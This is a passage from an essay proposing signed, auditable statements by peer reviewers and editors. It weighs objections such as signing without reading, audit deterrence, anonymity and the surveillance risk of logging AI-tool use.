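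The scheme helps less if the reviewer objects that the laboratory ran the wrong control. The reviewer can certify their reasons and how sure they are, and the editor can certify whether they asked a second expert or relied on one reviewer. The authors would at least know how much the decision rested on a single opinion.

### Objections

People may sign without reading. Frontiers has some evidence about this from an AI tool that flags manuscripts for a closer look at their ethics. Either the handling editor or the editorial office could resolve each flag. *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, by Waymouth, Slater and colleagues, reports that the share that editors resolved fell from 40% in September 2022 to 20% in November 2023. In a later survey, a third of editors didn't know the check existed. Among those who had skipped some or all of the checks, 67% thought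 the office was supposed to do them. Only 16% of the editors responded, and those who ignored the survey may well have ignored the check too.

These editors shared a job with an office and signed nothing, so the study supports giving each check to one person, though it doesn't show that the person would then do it. Spot checks would help. If a journal audits 5% of signed statements at random, an editor who signs 50 decisions without checking them has about a 92% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the audit always detects the problem. For a reviewer who signs five reviews, the chance is only about 23%. Audits would therefore deter editors fairly well but occasional reviewers only weakly, so the editor will have to check those reviewers' statements when they matter.

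A more serious worry is that the scheme creates moral crumple zones by making people sign for things they can't control. The third signature, the right to refuse and a standard of reasonable steps like the one in finance are meant to prevent this. Under that standard, an editor who checked the decisive objections has done enough, even if the decision was wrong. But the institution would normally judge whether its own editor had been careless or overworked, and it has an interest in the answer. Banks have an outside regulator for this but journals don't, so an outside arbitrator would make the scheme much fairer.

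Fewer people might volunteer to review under this scheme, but the extra work is small if it covers only decisive objections. ICML's 2026 reviewers wrote about five reviews each, so five more minutes on each review would add about 25 minutes per reviewer. The higher refusal rate in the *BMJ*'s first trial came from telling authors the reviewer's name, which this scheme does not do. Some people will still dislike signing a formal statement for unpaid work, and a journal would have to try the scheme to find out how many.

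Keeping the names private also addresses most concerns about anonymity. Editors already sign their letters, and authors would learn no more about who their reviewers are than they do now. A leak of the journal's records, like the one at ICLR, would expose reviewers more than it would today, so the journal should store the signed statements separately from the reviews and restrict who can open them.

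Logs are harder to defend. Ye warns that detailed records of how people work can turn into surveillance, or into crude judgements about who made an effort, and that people who fear this will move to private tools that nobody else can see. For this reason, the full record that the EUI Library recommends seems excessive. A journal could instead log only what passes through its own tools, open the log only when someone appeals, and delete it after a fixed period. But if the laboratory's reviewer used a personal LLM account, the journal would have no log of it and would depend on the reviewer's honesty. That is probably acceptable, because the editor can establish that the objection is false by opening the supplement, whatever the reviewer typed.

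### When a signature is more than a formality

Whatever scheme an institution chooses, the signature is worth little to an author unless the person who signs:

- makes a specific claim that someone could show to be false
- has the relevant material and enough time to check it
- can refuse to sign, or can send the decision back
- knows beforehand that an informed person may ask for their reasons
- can get the decision reopened if the claim turns out to be wrong.

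A reviewer's declaration about AI use usually fails the first condition because it makes no claim about the paper. A name printed on an article comes closer, but only for accepted papers. Britain's senior managers meet most of the conditions, but it is doubtful that they meet the first as long as nobody can say exactly what counts as taking reasonable steps with AI.

The editor in the laboratory's case had the supplement and could have declined to recommend rejection. But nobody asked the editor to state that the control was missing, and the editor couldn't make the committee vote again. A journal could fix both problems by changing a form and a rule. Giving editors enough time is harder, because the journal would have to recruit more editors or handle fewer papers, and an editor can't do either alone.
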